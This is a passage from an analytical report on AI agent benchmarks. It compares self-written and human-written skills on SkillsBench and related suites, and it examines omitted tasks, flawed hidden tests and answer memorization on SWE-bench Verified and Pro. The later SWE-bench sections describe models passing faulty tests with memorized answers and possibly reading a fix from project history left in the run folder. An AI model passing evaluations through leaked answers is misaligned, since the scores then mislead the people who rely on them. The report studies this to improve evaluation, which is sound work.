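A user could load MUSE's skills where they exist and human-written ones elsewhere. This combination would score 62.2% (derived), better than either set alone. The estimate assumes the user wants the same 75 tasks done again.

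### Headroom on the larger set

Raising MUSE's score on the 47 tasks it covers from 85.24% to 100% would add 9.25 points to its all-task score. Covering the other 28 tasks would add 31.8 points if MUSE did as well on them as on those 47, but only 8.8 if it did as well as it does with human-written skills. The simple formula again makes coverage look more than three times as important as quality, but the two are about equal with the more realistic 8.8-point figure.

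| Change to MUSE's skills (derived) | Gain in the 75-task score |
|---|---|
| The 28 uncovered tasks reach 85.24% | 31.8 points |
| The 28 uncovered tasks reach the human-skill score of 23.6% | 8.8 points |
| The 47 covered tasks reach 100% | 9.25 points |

The break-even point is 24.8%. If new skills would bring the 28 tasks above that average, full coverage is worth more than perfect quality.

Even so, MUSE could probably still gain points more easily by increasing coverage. As before, the comparison is between perfect scores on the covered tasks and human-level scores on the rest, and MUSE's skills already do better than the human-written ones on the covered tasks.

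### The same skills in another agent

For the transfer test, Lin and colleagues loaded each agent's skills into Hermes, which had written none of them, and used the same harness in every condition.

| Skills loaded into Hermes | Tasks with a skill | Score on those tasks | All-task score | Change from no skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 37.24% | – |
| Written by MUSE | 47 | 82.8% | 51.90% | +14.66 points |
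| Written by Claude Code | 44 | 78.4% (derived) | 45.97% | +8.73 points |
| Written by Codex | 47 | 59.1% (derived) | 37.01% | −0.23 points |
| Written by people | 75 | 48.02% | 48.02% | +10.78 points |

The skills from Codex and Claude Code did almost equally well with the agents that wrote them, at about 75%. In Hermes, their scores on their covered tasks were 19 points apart. Codex's skills may rely on tools or behaviors that Hermes lacks. Broken runs now count as zero, so the gap could also come from more Hermes runs breaking with Codex's skills.

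The two scores behind the −0.23 points treat the 28 tasks without a Codex skill differently. The no-skill score includes whatever Hermes achieved on those tasks by itself, while the score with Codex's skills counts them as zero. The figure therefore doesn't by itself show that Codex's skills were useless or slightly harmful to Hermes.

Without skills, Hermes's scores on all 75 tasks sum to 75 × 37.24 = 2,793 percentage points. With Codex's skills, its scores on the 47 covered tasks sum to 2,776, only 17 points fewer. One pass in five runs on a single task adds 20 points. So if Hermes passed even one of its 140 no-skill runs on the 28 uncovered tasks, Codex's skills raised its average score slightly on the covered tasks, and zero-fill turned that gain into a loss.

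This could easily have happened. In the first version's runs, Hermes without skills passed jax-computing-basics all five times, while Codex failed it all five times. If that happened again in July, Codex had no successful run from which to write a skill, and zero-fill lowered Hermes's score on the task by 100 points. Backfilling that one task would raise the average by 1.3 points, from −0.23 to +1.1.

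Whether Codex's skills helped Hermes depends on Hermes's no-skill score on the 47 tasks that Codex covered, which is unpublished. That score can be at most 59.4%, which would require Hermes to have scored zero on the other 28 tasks. If it is below 59.1%, the skills helped.

Lin and colleagues publish this figure for the 47 tasks that MUSE covered. Hermes scored 59.0% on them without skills, 64.3% with human-written skills and 82.8% with MUSE's. Almost all of Hermes's no-skill total came from these tasks. The other 28 contributed about 20 points, equivalent to a single passed run, so zero-fill lowered the score with MUSE's skills by only about 0.3 points in the transfer test.

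Backfill probably wouldn't change the order of the three skill sets. For Codex's skills to catch up with MUSE's, Hermes would have to average about 41% without skills on 28 tasks that Codex could not solve with the same model. For Claude Code's skills, Hermes would have to average 15% on the 31 tasks they don't cover. That is less implausible, but still high given Hermes's low scores on the tasks MUSE's skills don't cover.

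Hermes's 23.8-point gain from MUSE's skills is also more trustworthy in one respect than MUSE's gain from its own skills. Hermes's no-skill runs were not used to choose the 47 tasks, so the selection did not favour tasks on which Hermes had been lucky. But Hermes, like MUSE, used each skill only on the task it came from.

With Hermes, MUSE's skills beat human-written ones on the covered tasks and still lead by 3.9 points over all 75, so there is no reversal. In the first version, human-written skills led overall, 61.21% to 58.40%. Missing skills lowered MUSE's overall result relative to human-written skills by nearly the same amount in both versions, 7.8 points then and 7.7 now, but the covered tasks contributed 11.6 points in MUSE's favor, up from 5.0 (all derived). Hermes's score with human-written skills on covered tasks fell from 77.8% to 64.3%, while its score with MUSE's skills barely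 changed. The added tasks or the new rule for broken runs could explain this too.

The better skill set over the full benchmark depends on the agent that uses it. MUSE does better with the human-written skills and Hermes with the skills that MUSE wrote, even though 28 tasks count as zero.

### A second benchmark without a coverage figure

The revision also includes results on a second benchmark, *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It has 20 tasks, each in several versions with different data or wording, for a total of 100 instances. An agent writes skills from one instance of a task, and a test agent then uses them on all of that task's instances. This is a better test of whether a skill is reusable than a retest on the identical task, though the instances are still very similar.

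Zhong and colleagues kept only instances that an agent without skills passed in at most half of ten runs and that an agent with the human-written skill solved at least once. As a result, skills matter far more here than on SkillsBench. Their test agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 10.17% without skills and 74.50% with human-written ones.

In Lin and colleagues' experiment, MUSE scored 72% with human-written skills and 48% with its own. This 24-point gap is almost four times as large as MUSE's gap on SkillsBench. With their own skills, Codex scored 40% and Claude Code scored 37%.

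One possible reason is low coverage, since MUSE learns from its own successes and this benchmark selects tasks that agents rarely solve unaided. Another possible reason is that MUSE's skills work less well when the data or the wording changes. Lin and colleagues give no coverage figure for this benchmark, so readers can't tell whether MUSE needs more skills or better ones.

MUSE, Codex and Claude Code finish in the same order on both benchmarks, but this is weaker confirmation than two independent benchmarks would give, because Zhong and colleagues adapted 17 of their 20 tasks from SkillsBench. Those 17 include earthquake-plate-calculation and enterprise-information-search, two of the 16 tasks for which MUSE could not write a skill in the first version.

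The two papers also use different averages. Zhong and colleagues average within each task first, so every task has the same weight. Lin and colleagues count successes over the 100 instances, so a task with six instances has three times the weight of a task with two. Recounting Zhong and colleagues' human-skill results this way gives 73% instead of 74.50% (derived).

That is a small change, but the differences between the agents are small too. MUSE leads Codex by eight instances, and the standard error of that lead is about 7 points if one treats all the results as independent. Codex leads Claude Code by three.

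## Human-written skills on SkillsBench: what lies behind an average gain

The human-written skills that served as a yardstick for MUSE come from SkillsBench, which measures how much such skills help. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, and human-written skills raised the average score from 33.9% to 50.5%. Few tasks gained close to the average of 16.6 points. Skills took some tasks from almost certain failure to almost certain success and made no difference to others. Tasks that agents fail with or without skills bias the average gain downward, while reviewers biased it upward because they tended to reject tasks on which skills made no difference.

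### Tasks, skills and runs

For the first version of SkillsBench (February 2026), 105 volunteers wrote 322 candidate tasks, of which 86 passed review. Each task has an instruction, a container with the data, a reference solution and a program that checks the result. The volunteer also supplies the skills, which must be useful for a whole class of tasks and may not contain the answer. The instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent has to notice that one is relevant.

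BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1* uses the current 87 tasks and excludes another 14 that need login credentials or don't work with the standard set-up. Each combination attempts each task three times with skills and three times without, for about 9,400 runs in all. Both averages are all-task scores over the same 87 tasks, which avoids the unequal comparison in the first MUSE paper.

Newer models score higher. Vals AI's *SkillsBench* (2026), a separate set of runs by a company that tests models, has 36 combinations as of 19 November 2026. The leader, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scores 69.8% with skills. Vals AI shows gains from skills for ten models, ranging from 17.6 to 25.4 points. These may be the ten largest gains, so the typical gain could be lower.

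### Where the 16.6 points come from

On one task, agents scored 0% without skills and 81.5% with them. Each condition had 54 runs, so this is equivalent to going from no passes to 44. Another task went from 1.9% to 94.4%, or from one pass to 51. Each gain adds about one percentage point to the 87-task average (derived). Scores fell on 13 tasks.

In the first version, with 84 tasks and seven combinations of model and harness, the average gain from skills was 16.2 points. The ten tasks that gained most account for about 55% of it, and the other 74 gained only about 8 points on average. Three of the top ten were never solved without skills, and they contribute 2.7 of the 16.2 points (all derived). Those 2.7 points reflect wider coverage, if a task counts as covered once any of the seven combinations has solved it.

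One of those three tasks, sales-pivot-analysis, asks for Excel pivot tables built from population and income data. Without skills, the agents loaded the data correctly but couldn't create a pivot table from code. With the skill, which explains how to do this, six of the seven combinations passed at least 80% of their runs. For flood-risk-analysis, the skill gives the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for floods, and the pass rate rose from 2.9% to 80%. An agent can therefore score at or near zero because it lacks one piece of knowledge, even when it can do the rest of the task.

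Some of the drops may be due to chance. In the first version, 16 tasks scored lower with skills. The largest drop was 39 points, but the next three were only 11 to 14. With 35 runs in each condition, the difference between two pass rates near 50% has a standard error of about 12 points (derived). With the latest version's 54 runs per condition, it is just under 10 points. A small drop on one of the 13 tasks is therefore weak evidence that its skill does harm.

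### Normalized gain and tasks that nobody solves

A model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, so comparing plain gains is unfair to strong models. Li and colleagues therefore also report *normalized gain*, a measure from physics teaching:

g = (after − before) / (1 − before)

The value g is the share of the possible improvement that was achieved. An agent that goes from 90% to 95% has g = 0.5, and so does one that goes from 10% to 55%. Li and colleagues warn that these are very different achievements, and report the plain gain alongside g. For SkillsBench as a whole, g is 16.6/66.1, or about 0.25.

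Normalized gain fully corrects for tasks that agents always solve. It doesn't correct for tasks that they never solve, and these reduce it even more than they reduce the plain gain. Suppose skills raise the score on 60 tasks from 50% to 75%, and somebody then adds 40 more tasks on which skills make no difference:

| Tasks in the benchmark | Before | After | Plain gain | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 tasks alone | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 0.50 |
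| With 40 tasks the agent always solves | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 0.50 |
| With 40 tasks the agent never solves | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 0.21 |

The 40 easy tasks leave no room for improvement, so they don't affect g. The 40 impossible tasks count as room for improvement in which the skills produced no gain.

The latest version of the SkillsBench paper doesn't report how many tasks stay near zero in both conditions. The first version lists 16 of its 84 tasks as unsolved by every model in every condition. One of them, taxonomy-tree-merge, is also the task with the 39-point drop, which would be impossible if every run had scored zero. Perhaps the task gives partial credit and no run passed completely. Leaving out the other 15 raises the average gain from 16.2 to 19.7 points and g from 0.21 to 0.28 (derived).

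Twelve of the 16 are still in the benchmark. If all 18 combinations always fail those twelve, the gain on the other 75 tasks is 19.3 points instead of 16.6, and g is 0.32 instead of 0.25 (derived). The true figures could be lower, because newer models have probably solved some of the twelve, or higher, because some of the newly added tasks may be too hard for every combination. In the first MUSE experiment, the agent ran on the much newer GPT-5.5 and still scored zero on eight or nine of 51 tasks, both with and without human-written skills.

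16.6 is still the more useful number for someone who can't tell in advance which tasks no skill can help with, because it includes those tasks.

### Tasks chosen because skills help

Reviewers tested candidate tasks with and without their skills, and rejected those with no measurable difference. This is sensible for a benchmark that compares how well agents use skills, because a task on which the skill changes nothing can't help with that comparison. But it makes the average gain larger than it would be on tasks chosen without looking at the effect. With 29 more tasks on which skills did nothing, for example, the 16.6-point gain would shrink to about 12 points (derived).

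This differs from the selection problem in the MUSE experiments, where the same runs selected the tasks and supplied the no-skill score. The SkillsBench reviewers seem to have used separate test runs. If so, a task included because of a lucky difference would show its true, smaller effect in the published runs. The average would then be a fair estimate for these 87 tasks, but not for tasks in general.

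The reviewers' rule should also have excluded tasks that agents fail in both conditions, since skills make no measurable difference there either, but at least 15 such tasks got into the first version. Either the reviewers made exceptions or their test runs included a few successes that the published runs did not.

Another reason for caution is that each skill fits its task unusually well. *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the first version, points out that the same person usually wrote the task and its skill. For example, the task sec-financial-report covers changes in hedge fund holdings between the second and third quarters of 2025, and its skill includes a script for comparing those two quarters. Outside the benchmark, an agent may have to search a large collection for a suitable skill, and the best match may be for a somewhat different job. The critique suggests that the average gain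 may therefore be an upper bound. That seems right for skills downloaded from a public collection, but less so for a company that writes a skill for a job it does every week.

### Public skills without a test for usefulness

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-Skills-Bench* in the opposite order, starting from the skills. They took 98 public software engineering skills from a marketplace and paired each with a real code repository. For each skill, a model wrote ten programming assignments that should call for it. Four model-harness combinations then attempted every assignment once with the skill and once without.

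| | SkillsBench | SWE-Skills-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A volunteer's task | A public skill |
| How skill and task came together | The volunteer wrote a skill for the task | A model wrote assignments for the skill |
| Selected for a measurable effect | Yes | No |
| Field | Eight domains | Software engineering |
| Reward | Pass or fail | Share of checks passed |
| Average without and with skills | 33.9% and 50.5% | 76.6% and 76.9% |
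| Normalized gain (derived) | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The high starting score of 76.6% can't explain the tiny gain, because the normalized gain is tiny too. In about a third of the 3,920 pairs of runs, both runs passed every check, so the skill couldn't raise the score. But in slightly more than a third, both runs failed the same checks, so the skill didn't help even though there was room for improvement.

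Han and colleagues classify four of the skills as helpful, two as harmful and the other 92 as having no statistically significant effect. Their test has a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, so even if none of the 98 skills had any effect, it could flag about five (derived), almost as many as the six it did flag. The two largest effects are probably real, though, because they have the same sign in all four combinations. A skill for the configuration library Viper raised the score by 17.7 points, and a skill for asyncio, a Python tool for running tasks concurrently, lowered it by 17.0. With only ten assignments per skill, the test could also miss modest effects among the 92, but the average gain of 0.3 points suggests that any benefits and harms roughly cancel out.

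Much of the difference from SkillsBench may come from the field, software engineering. In the first version of SkillsBench, it had the smallest gain of the 11 domains, 4.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that models already know this field well from their training. The choice of tasks and skills could explain much of the remaining gap between 4.5 and 0.3 points. Han and colleagues loaded the whole skill at the start of each run, whereas SkillsBench agents have to find it, so the gap can't be due to agents overlooking the skills.

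The programming benchmark also shows how a skill can make an agent fail a task it can otherwise do. One assignment asked for four files in a folder called "ci". The skill contained a template for almost the same job but with a different folder, and the agent followed the template. The agent passed all 16 checks without the skill but failed 14 of them with it. Han and colleagues found 118 pairs in which the skill lowered the score by 50 points or more. In 39 of these, the checks reported a missing or misplaced file in the run with the skill. An all-or-nothing grader would give such a run zero, the same score it would give an agent that didn't know how to do the task.

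### Skills written before the first attempt

Li and colleagues also tested agents that received no human-written skills and had to write their own before starting the task. In the latest version, the three combinations tested scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. In the first version, five combinations lost an average of 1.3 points.

Missing runs may explain part of the larger loss, but probably not all of it. Some runs with self-written skills are missing, and they count as zeros because the score still divides by all 87 tasks. If the missing runs are spread evenly over the tasks and the no-skill score is near the overall average of 33.9%, about a quarter of the runs would have to be missing to lower the score by 8.1 points (derived).

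MUSE's self-written skills, by contrast, raised its all-task score, even when tasks without a skill counted as zero. The results can differ because the skills were written at different times in the two experiments. An agent that hasn't tried the task can write down only what it already believes, with no feedback on whether that is right. In the first version of SkillsBench, skills written this way were often vague. Some, for instance, recommended a data library without explaining which functions to use. In other cases the model didn't realise that the task needed specialist knowledge. An agent that writes the skill after a success can record steps that it knows passed the checks, and MUSE then used those steps on the same task.

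Waiting for a success before writing a skill also limits the damage a bad skill can do. In SkillsBench, the agent writes skills for every task, including those it misunderstands, and a wrong instruction can make it fail a task it would otherwise have solved. Writing skills also takes time from the run. MUSE doesn't write a skill for a task it has never solved, and its score on such tasks is so close to zero that it can hardly fall.

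SkillsBench tests whether an agent benefits from writing itself advice before its first attempt, and MUSE tests whether an agent can reuse a solution that worked, so neither result settles whether models can write good skills.

### Crashed runs and time-outs

In the first version, 2.3% of runs ended in infrastructure errors, and Li and colleagues scored these as zero. A quarter of the errors came from a single task, scheduling-email-assistant. Its set-up required Google login credentials that the test environment didn't have, so those zeros reflected a problem with the environment rather than the agents' performance. The task is no longer among the 87.

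For the latest version, Li and colleagues report a runtime error rate of 0.8% and again score these errors as zero. They also say that they repeat runs without a valid score. The two rules are compatible if a run counts as zero only when repeating it doesn't help. The errors could change the average gain by at most 1.6 points (derived), even if all of them fell in the same condition and every affected run would otherwise have passed.

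Time-outs matter more because they are far more common. In the latest version, a timed-out run counts as a failure only if there is no properly completed run to use instead. In the earlier example of a task with two passes, one failure and two time-outs, the time-outs don't count because the three completed runs are enough.

BenchFlow's public leaderboard follows yet another rule and excludes runs that time out. If every run of a task times out, the task scores zero in the paper but has no effect on the leaderboard score.

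In the first version's failure counts, time-outs made up about 13% of the runs without skills and 11% of those with skills. Skills raise the pass rate over all runs by 17.3 points if time-outs count as failures, and by 19.2 points if they are left out (derived).

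## SWE-bench Verified: omitted tasks and broken tasks

Developers sometimes leave out tasks that their own systems can't run, which changes the denominator of a benchmark score. This happened on SWE-bench Verified, which most leading developers used to advertise their coding models. GPT-5's score of 74.9% in August 2025 covered only 477 tasks, while Claude Opus 4.1's score of 74.5%, published two days earlier, covered all 500. Which model was ahead depends on the 23 tasks that GPT-5's score omitted. Many of the 500 tasks also have faulty tests. In February 2026, OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks, which seemed to limit scores to about 84%, but the best model had reached 97% by September.

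### 500 bug reports and their hidden tests

The tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent works on the code as it was before the project's developers fixed the reported problem. Its work is graded with tests from the developers' fix, and the agent doesn't see those tests.

The developers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that are just as good. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the original SWE-bench, in which the agent is given a bug report about the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignoring an option called "copy". To pass, the agent's code must produce a warning in the exact words that the developers agreed on in a discussion the agent can't read.

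To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. Three people reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the original.

If the 500 tasks are typical of those kept after screening, these figures imply that GPT-4o scored roughly 8% on the discarded tasks (derived from S = C·Q + (1 − C)·U). The tasks that reviewers rejected were therefore much harder to pass, but not always impossible.

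### Scores on 477, 484, 489 and 500 tasks

To grade an answer, an evaluator has to recreate an old version of the project and the software it depended on. This sometimes fails, for example because a test needs network access or a project needs package versions that conflict with each other. The research group Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks for such reasons and uses the other 484 (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

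OpenAI left out 23 tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes the remaining 477 as a fixed subset used for all of the company's SWE-bench runs, so the omission doesn't distort comparisons among its own models. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 489 tasks compatible with its infrastructure. For later releases, Anthropic fixed the compatibility problems and used all 500.

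An evaluator can reasonably leave out a task when even the correct solution fails on its machines, because a zero would reflect the machines and not the agent. But other evaluators did run these tasks, so the omitted results should be treated as missing data. The score should therefore be reported as a range, with a lower bound that counts every missing result as a failure and an upper bound that counts every one as a success.

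OpenAI published the lower bound for one model, GPT-4.1. A note in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* gives its score as 54.6%, or 52.1% if the 23 omitted tasks count as zero. The two figures are consistent, since 54.6% of 477 is about 260.4 tasks, which is 52.1% of 500. The fractional task count suggests that the score is an average over several runs. If GPT-4.1 had passed all 23 omitted tasks, its score would have been 56.7%.

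Two scores have been reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* gives 63.7% on 489 tasks, while *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) gives 62.3%. Counting the 11 omitted tasks as failures lowers 63.7% to 62.3%, so both scores probably come from the same runs.

| Model (all scores from 2025) | Tasks used | Published score | If it failed every omitted task | If it passed every omitted task |
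|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 63.7% | 62.3% | 64.5% (derived) |
| GPT-4.1 | 477 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% (derived) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 500 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5 | 477 | 74.9% | 71.5% (derived) | 76.1% (derived) |

### GPT-5 against Claude Opus 4.1

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) calls the model state of the art on key coding benchmarks and cites its score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. It lists the same 23 omitted tasks as the GPT-4.1 announcement but, unlike that announcement, doesn't give a score that counts them as zero. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported 74.5% on the full set and noted that OpenAI's scores cover only 477 tasks.

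GPT-5's possible range on all 500 tasks, 71.5% to 76.1%, includes Opus 4.1's score. GPT-5 passed about 357.3 tasks and Opus 4.1 about 372.5, a difference of 15.2, so GPT-5 would have needed to pass at least 16 of the 23 omitted tasks to score higher on the full benchmark.

Another fair comparison would use only the 477 tasks. Anthropic had results for all 500, so it could have recalculated Opus 4.1's score without rerunning anything. That score must be between 73.3% and 78.1% (derived), a range that includes GPT-5's 74.9%. Opus 4.1 was ahead on the shared tasks if it passed 15 or fewer of the other 23.

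GPT-5 needed to pass about 66% of the 23 omitted tasks to stay ahead. It passed 74.9% of the others, so it probably had a tiny lead if the omitted tasks are of average difficulty. But the omitted tasks are not a random sample. Seven come from the plotting library matplotlib and only two from the web framework Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks. A random selection of 23 would include about 11 Django tasks.

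Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had used the same tasks, a difference of 0.4 points would mean very little. It equals two tasks out of 500, and Dong and colleagues' test can reliably detect only gaps of about 6.3 points or more. The configurations also differed. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt telling it to check its solutions thoroughly, and Anthropic reported the better of its results with and without extended reasoning. The two announcements don't establish which model was better at these tasks.

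Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* later listed GPT-5 at 69.0% on all 500 tasks, 5.9 points below OpenAI's figure. It used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness in which the model can only run shell commands. Even if GPT-5 fails all 23 omitted tasks, they would account for only 3.4 points of the gap. The rest must come from the harness, the prompt, the reasoning settings or chance.

Differences between harnesses have been even larger for other models. In 2025, Brand and Denain measured 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with the Agentless harness. Choosing between 477, 484, 489 and 500 tasks could not produce a gap that large.

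### When leaving out tasks matters

The effect of omitting tasks depends on how many there are and how the model does on them:

published score − all-task score = share of tasks omitted × (score on kept tasks − score on omitted tasks)

Omitting tasks doesn't change a model's score if the model does equally well on the omitted and remaining tasks. Epoch AI checked this for its 16 omitted tasks using GPT-5 Mini's results on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Leaving them out would change the score from 59.9% to 59.8%, which implies that GPT-5 Mini passed about 10 of the 16, close to its success rate on the rest.

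Epoch AI's subset omits 16 tasks, which could raise a model's score by at most 3.2 points, if the model passed all the kept tasks and failed all the omitted ones. Epoch AI expects a much smaller effect in practice, because models on the public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 tasks at least once. This seems right for those 16 tasks, but the leaderboard results are only indirect evidence about OpenAI's 23, a larger set that may differ in difficulty.

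An effect of 0.1 points can be ignored when two models are 10 points apart, but GPT-5's lead over Opus 4.1 was so small that a modest effect would have reversed it. For instance, if GPT-5 had passed half of the 23 omitted tasks, it would have scored 73.8% on the full benchmark, 0.7 points behind Opus 4.1 (derived).

By September 2026, the leading models differed by only about this much. In Vals AI's final results, which used the same harness and all 500 tasks for each model, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 scored 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2%. The gaps between them were three tasks and one task. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because the scores no longer separate new models.

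Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it had 3.0 points left to gain. The 23 tasks that OpenAI used to omit are worth 4.6 points. A model with a perfect score on the other 477 could score anywhere from 95.4% to 100% on the full benchmark, which would place it anywhere from a tie for fifth to first on Vals AI's list.

### What OpenAI found in the tasks that o3 failed

The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. The company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were to blame for the remaining failures, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. (The starting figure matches GPT-5's score on 477 tasks. If the 80.9% covers all 500, the real gain could be anywhere from 4.8 to 9.4 points.)

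OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
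| Tests check functions that the task description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% (derived) | 56 |

An example of the first problem is a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentions that name. An agent can write a working fix and still fail because it gave the function a different name.

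In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one of three bugs that the original developers fixed together, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which o3 had trouble with. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, which may include more broken ones.

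OpenAI doesn't define "consistently", so it's unclear how many of the 138 tasks were zero-success tasks for o3. The obvious reading, that o3 failed at least one of the 64 runs, doesn't fit o3's published score. A score of 69.1% on 477 tasks means o3 failed about 147 tasks in an average run, which is more than 138. Either o3 did better in the audit runs, or OpenAI left out tasks that o3 failed only occasionally.

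OpenAI's result was worse than earlier estimates. In June 2025, Brand and Denain checked by hand 40 of 85 tasks that none of the top five systems on the public leaderboard had solved. They judged 14 invalid and estimated that 5% to 10% of the full benchmark was faulty. OpenAI started from a larger group of tasks and found flaws in a larger share of them. The two groups of reviewers may also have applied different standards.

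Removing the 82 flawed tasks would give a cleaner benchmark but would probably favour o3, because the auditors looked for flaws only among tasks that o3 tended to fail. A task that o3 passed by guessing the right function name would remain, even if the same test had unfairly rejected another model's solution. Auditing randomly chosen tasks would avoid this bias.

The flaws also make the 80.9% hard to interpret. The best model solved 96.8% of the other 418 tasks if it failed all 82 flawed ones, but only 77.2% if it passed them all (both figures derived). Working out its actual score on the valid tasks would require its result on each task.

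### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django introduced this parameter around version 4.1, and added it to its solution.

The projects, the benchmark and its solutions are all public, so a model can easily encounter them in training. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description.

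GPT-5 could see the correct solution during these conversations and could have revealed parts of it. OpenAI used a second model to check for this, then reviewed the strongest published examples by hand. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker than the Gemini one because the hint already described most of a small Django fix, though GPT-5.2 also supplied a condition that was not in the hint. Gemini was given only a task's ID and reproduced details of both the problem and the solution, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them in training.

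This is good evidence that the models had seen some answers, but it doesn't show how many passes depended on that, since a model may have memorized a fix it could also have worked out.

A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic tried to measure how much memorization contributed to this lead. It estimated the probability that each solution was memorized, mainly from exact matches with the original code and comments. It then removed every task flagged for any model from all the models' scores, so that the models were still compared on the same tasks.

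At Anthropic's reference threshold, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, depending on the version of SWE-bench. Mythos Preview's lead shrank by at most 3.5 points, so memorized solutions don't seem to explain most of its 13-point lead on SWE-bench Verified.

However, this method could easily miss the kind of memorization that helps a model pass a faulty test. A model that has memorized only the name edit_only can write the rest of the solution itself, and its solution may not resemble the original closely enough to be flagged. The 3.5 points are therefore not an upper limit on what models gain from exposure.

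### How scores reached 97%

If the 82 flawed tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above 83.6%. Before Mythos Preview, some people expected scores to level off well below 100%. A commenter on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online discussion of the model's release, wrote that they hadn't been sure 93.9% was possible.

Claude Opus 5 passed 485 tasks in Vals AI's runs. OpenAI found 82 of the benchmark's tasks to be flawed, which leaves 418 others, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of the flawed tasks, or 82% of them (derived). Most of the flawed tasks can therefore be passed, at least by a model with the right knowledge.

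Some of that knowledge may come from ordinary skill. A capable agent can use the naming conventions in the surrounding code to work out the name that the tests expect. It may also fix related bugs that the description omits. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", which allows for the possibility that later models could solve some of them this way.

The other likely explanation is exposure to the answers, and the edit_only example shows how it can work. OpenAI may have added to the problem by publishing the missing names for a few tasks in its audit, where later models could read them. A model could also find an answer during the run if the project folder still contains the project's later history. Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks network access. Vals AI describes its test environments as isolated but doesn't mention removing the history.

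Available results don't show how much each explanation contributed, but the best models now solve nearly all of the tasks without a known flaw. Even if Claude Opus 5 passed all 82 flawed tasks, it must have passed at least 403 of the other 418, or 96.4% (derived). Exposure may have helped on those tasks too, so its success rate on new bug reports could be lower.

The remaining failures also have less to do with difficulty than they used to. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5 solved 84% of the tasks that human reviewers expected to take less than 15 minutes, but only 26% of those expected to take one to four hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 failed 18 tasks but solved all 45 that were expected to take more than an hour. This is consistent with faulty tests and bad luck causing many of the remaining failures, though Claude Opus 5 still did somewhat worse on the longer tasks.

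### The same problem in SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. OpenAI later audited its 731 public tasks as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of them are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

An automated filter first selected 286 suspicious tasks, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each task, and they judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected.

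One of the broken tasks is to format a table of contents. The instructions specify one space at the start of each line, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

As on SWE-bench Verified, the best score on SWE-bench Pro was too high for every broken task to be impossible. It was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks passed. At least 56 of those passes must have been on broken tasks if the lower count of 200 broken tasks is right, and at least 105 if the engineers' count of 249 is (derived).

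Some tests, though, check only part of what the task asks for, so an incomplete solution can pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose inadequate tests as the main problem. The other review put this figure at 4.1%. Removing these tasks could lower a model's score, whereas removing tasks with unfairly strict tests tends to raise it.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 had trouble passing, so it was unlikely to find many tests that were too easy. The 82 flawed tasks are therefore little help in estimating how many passes were undeserved.

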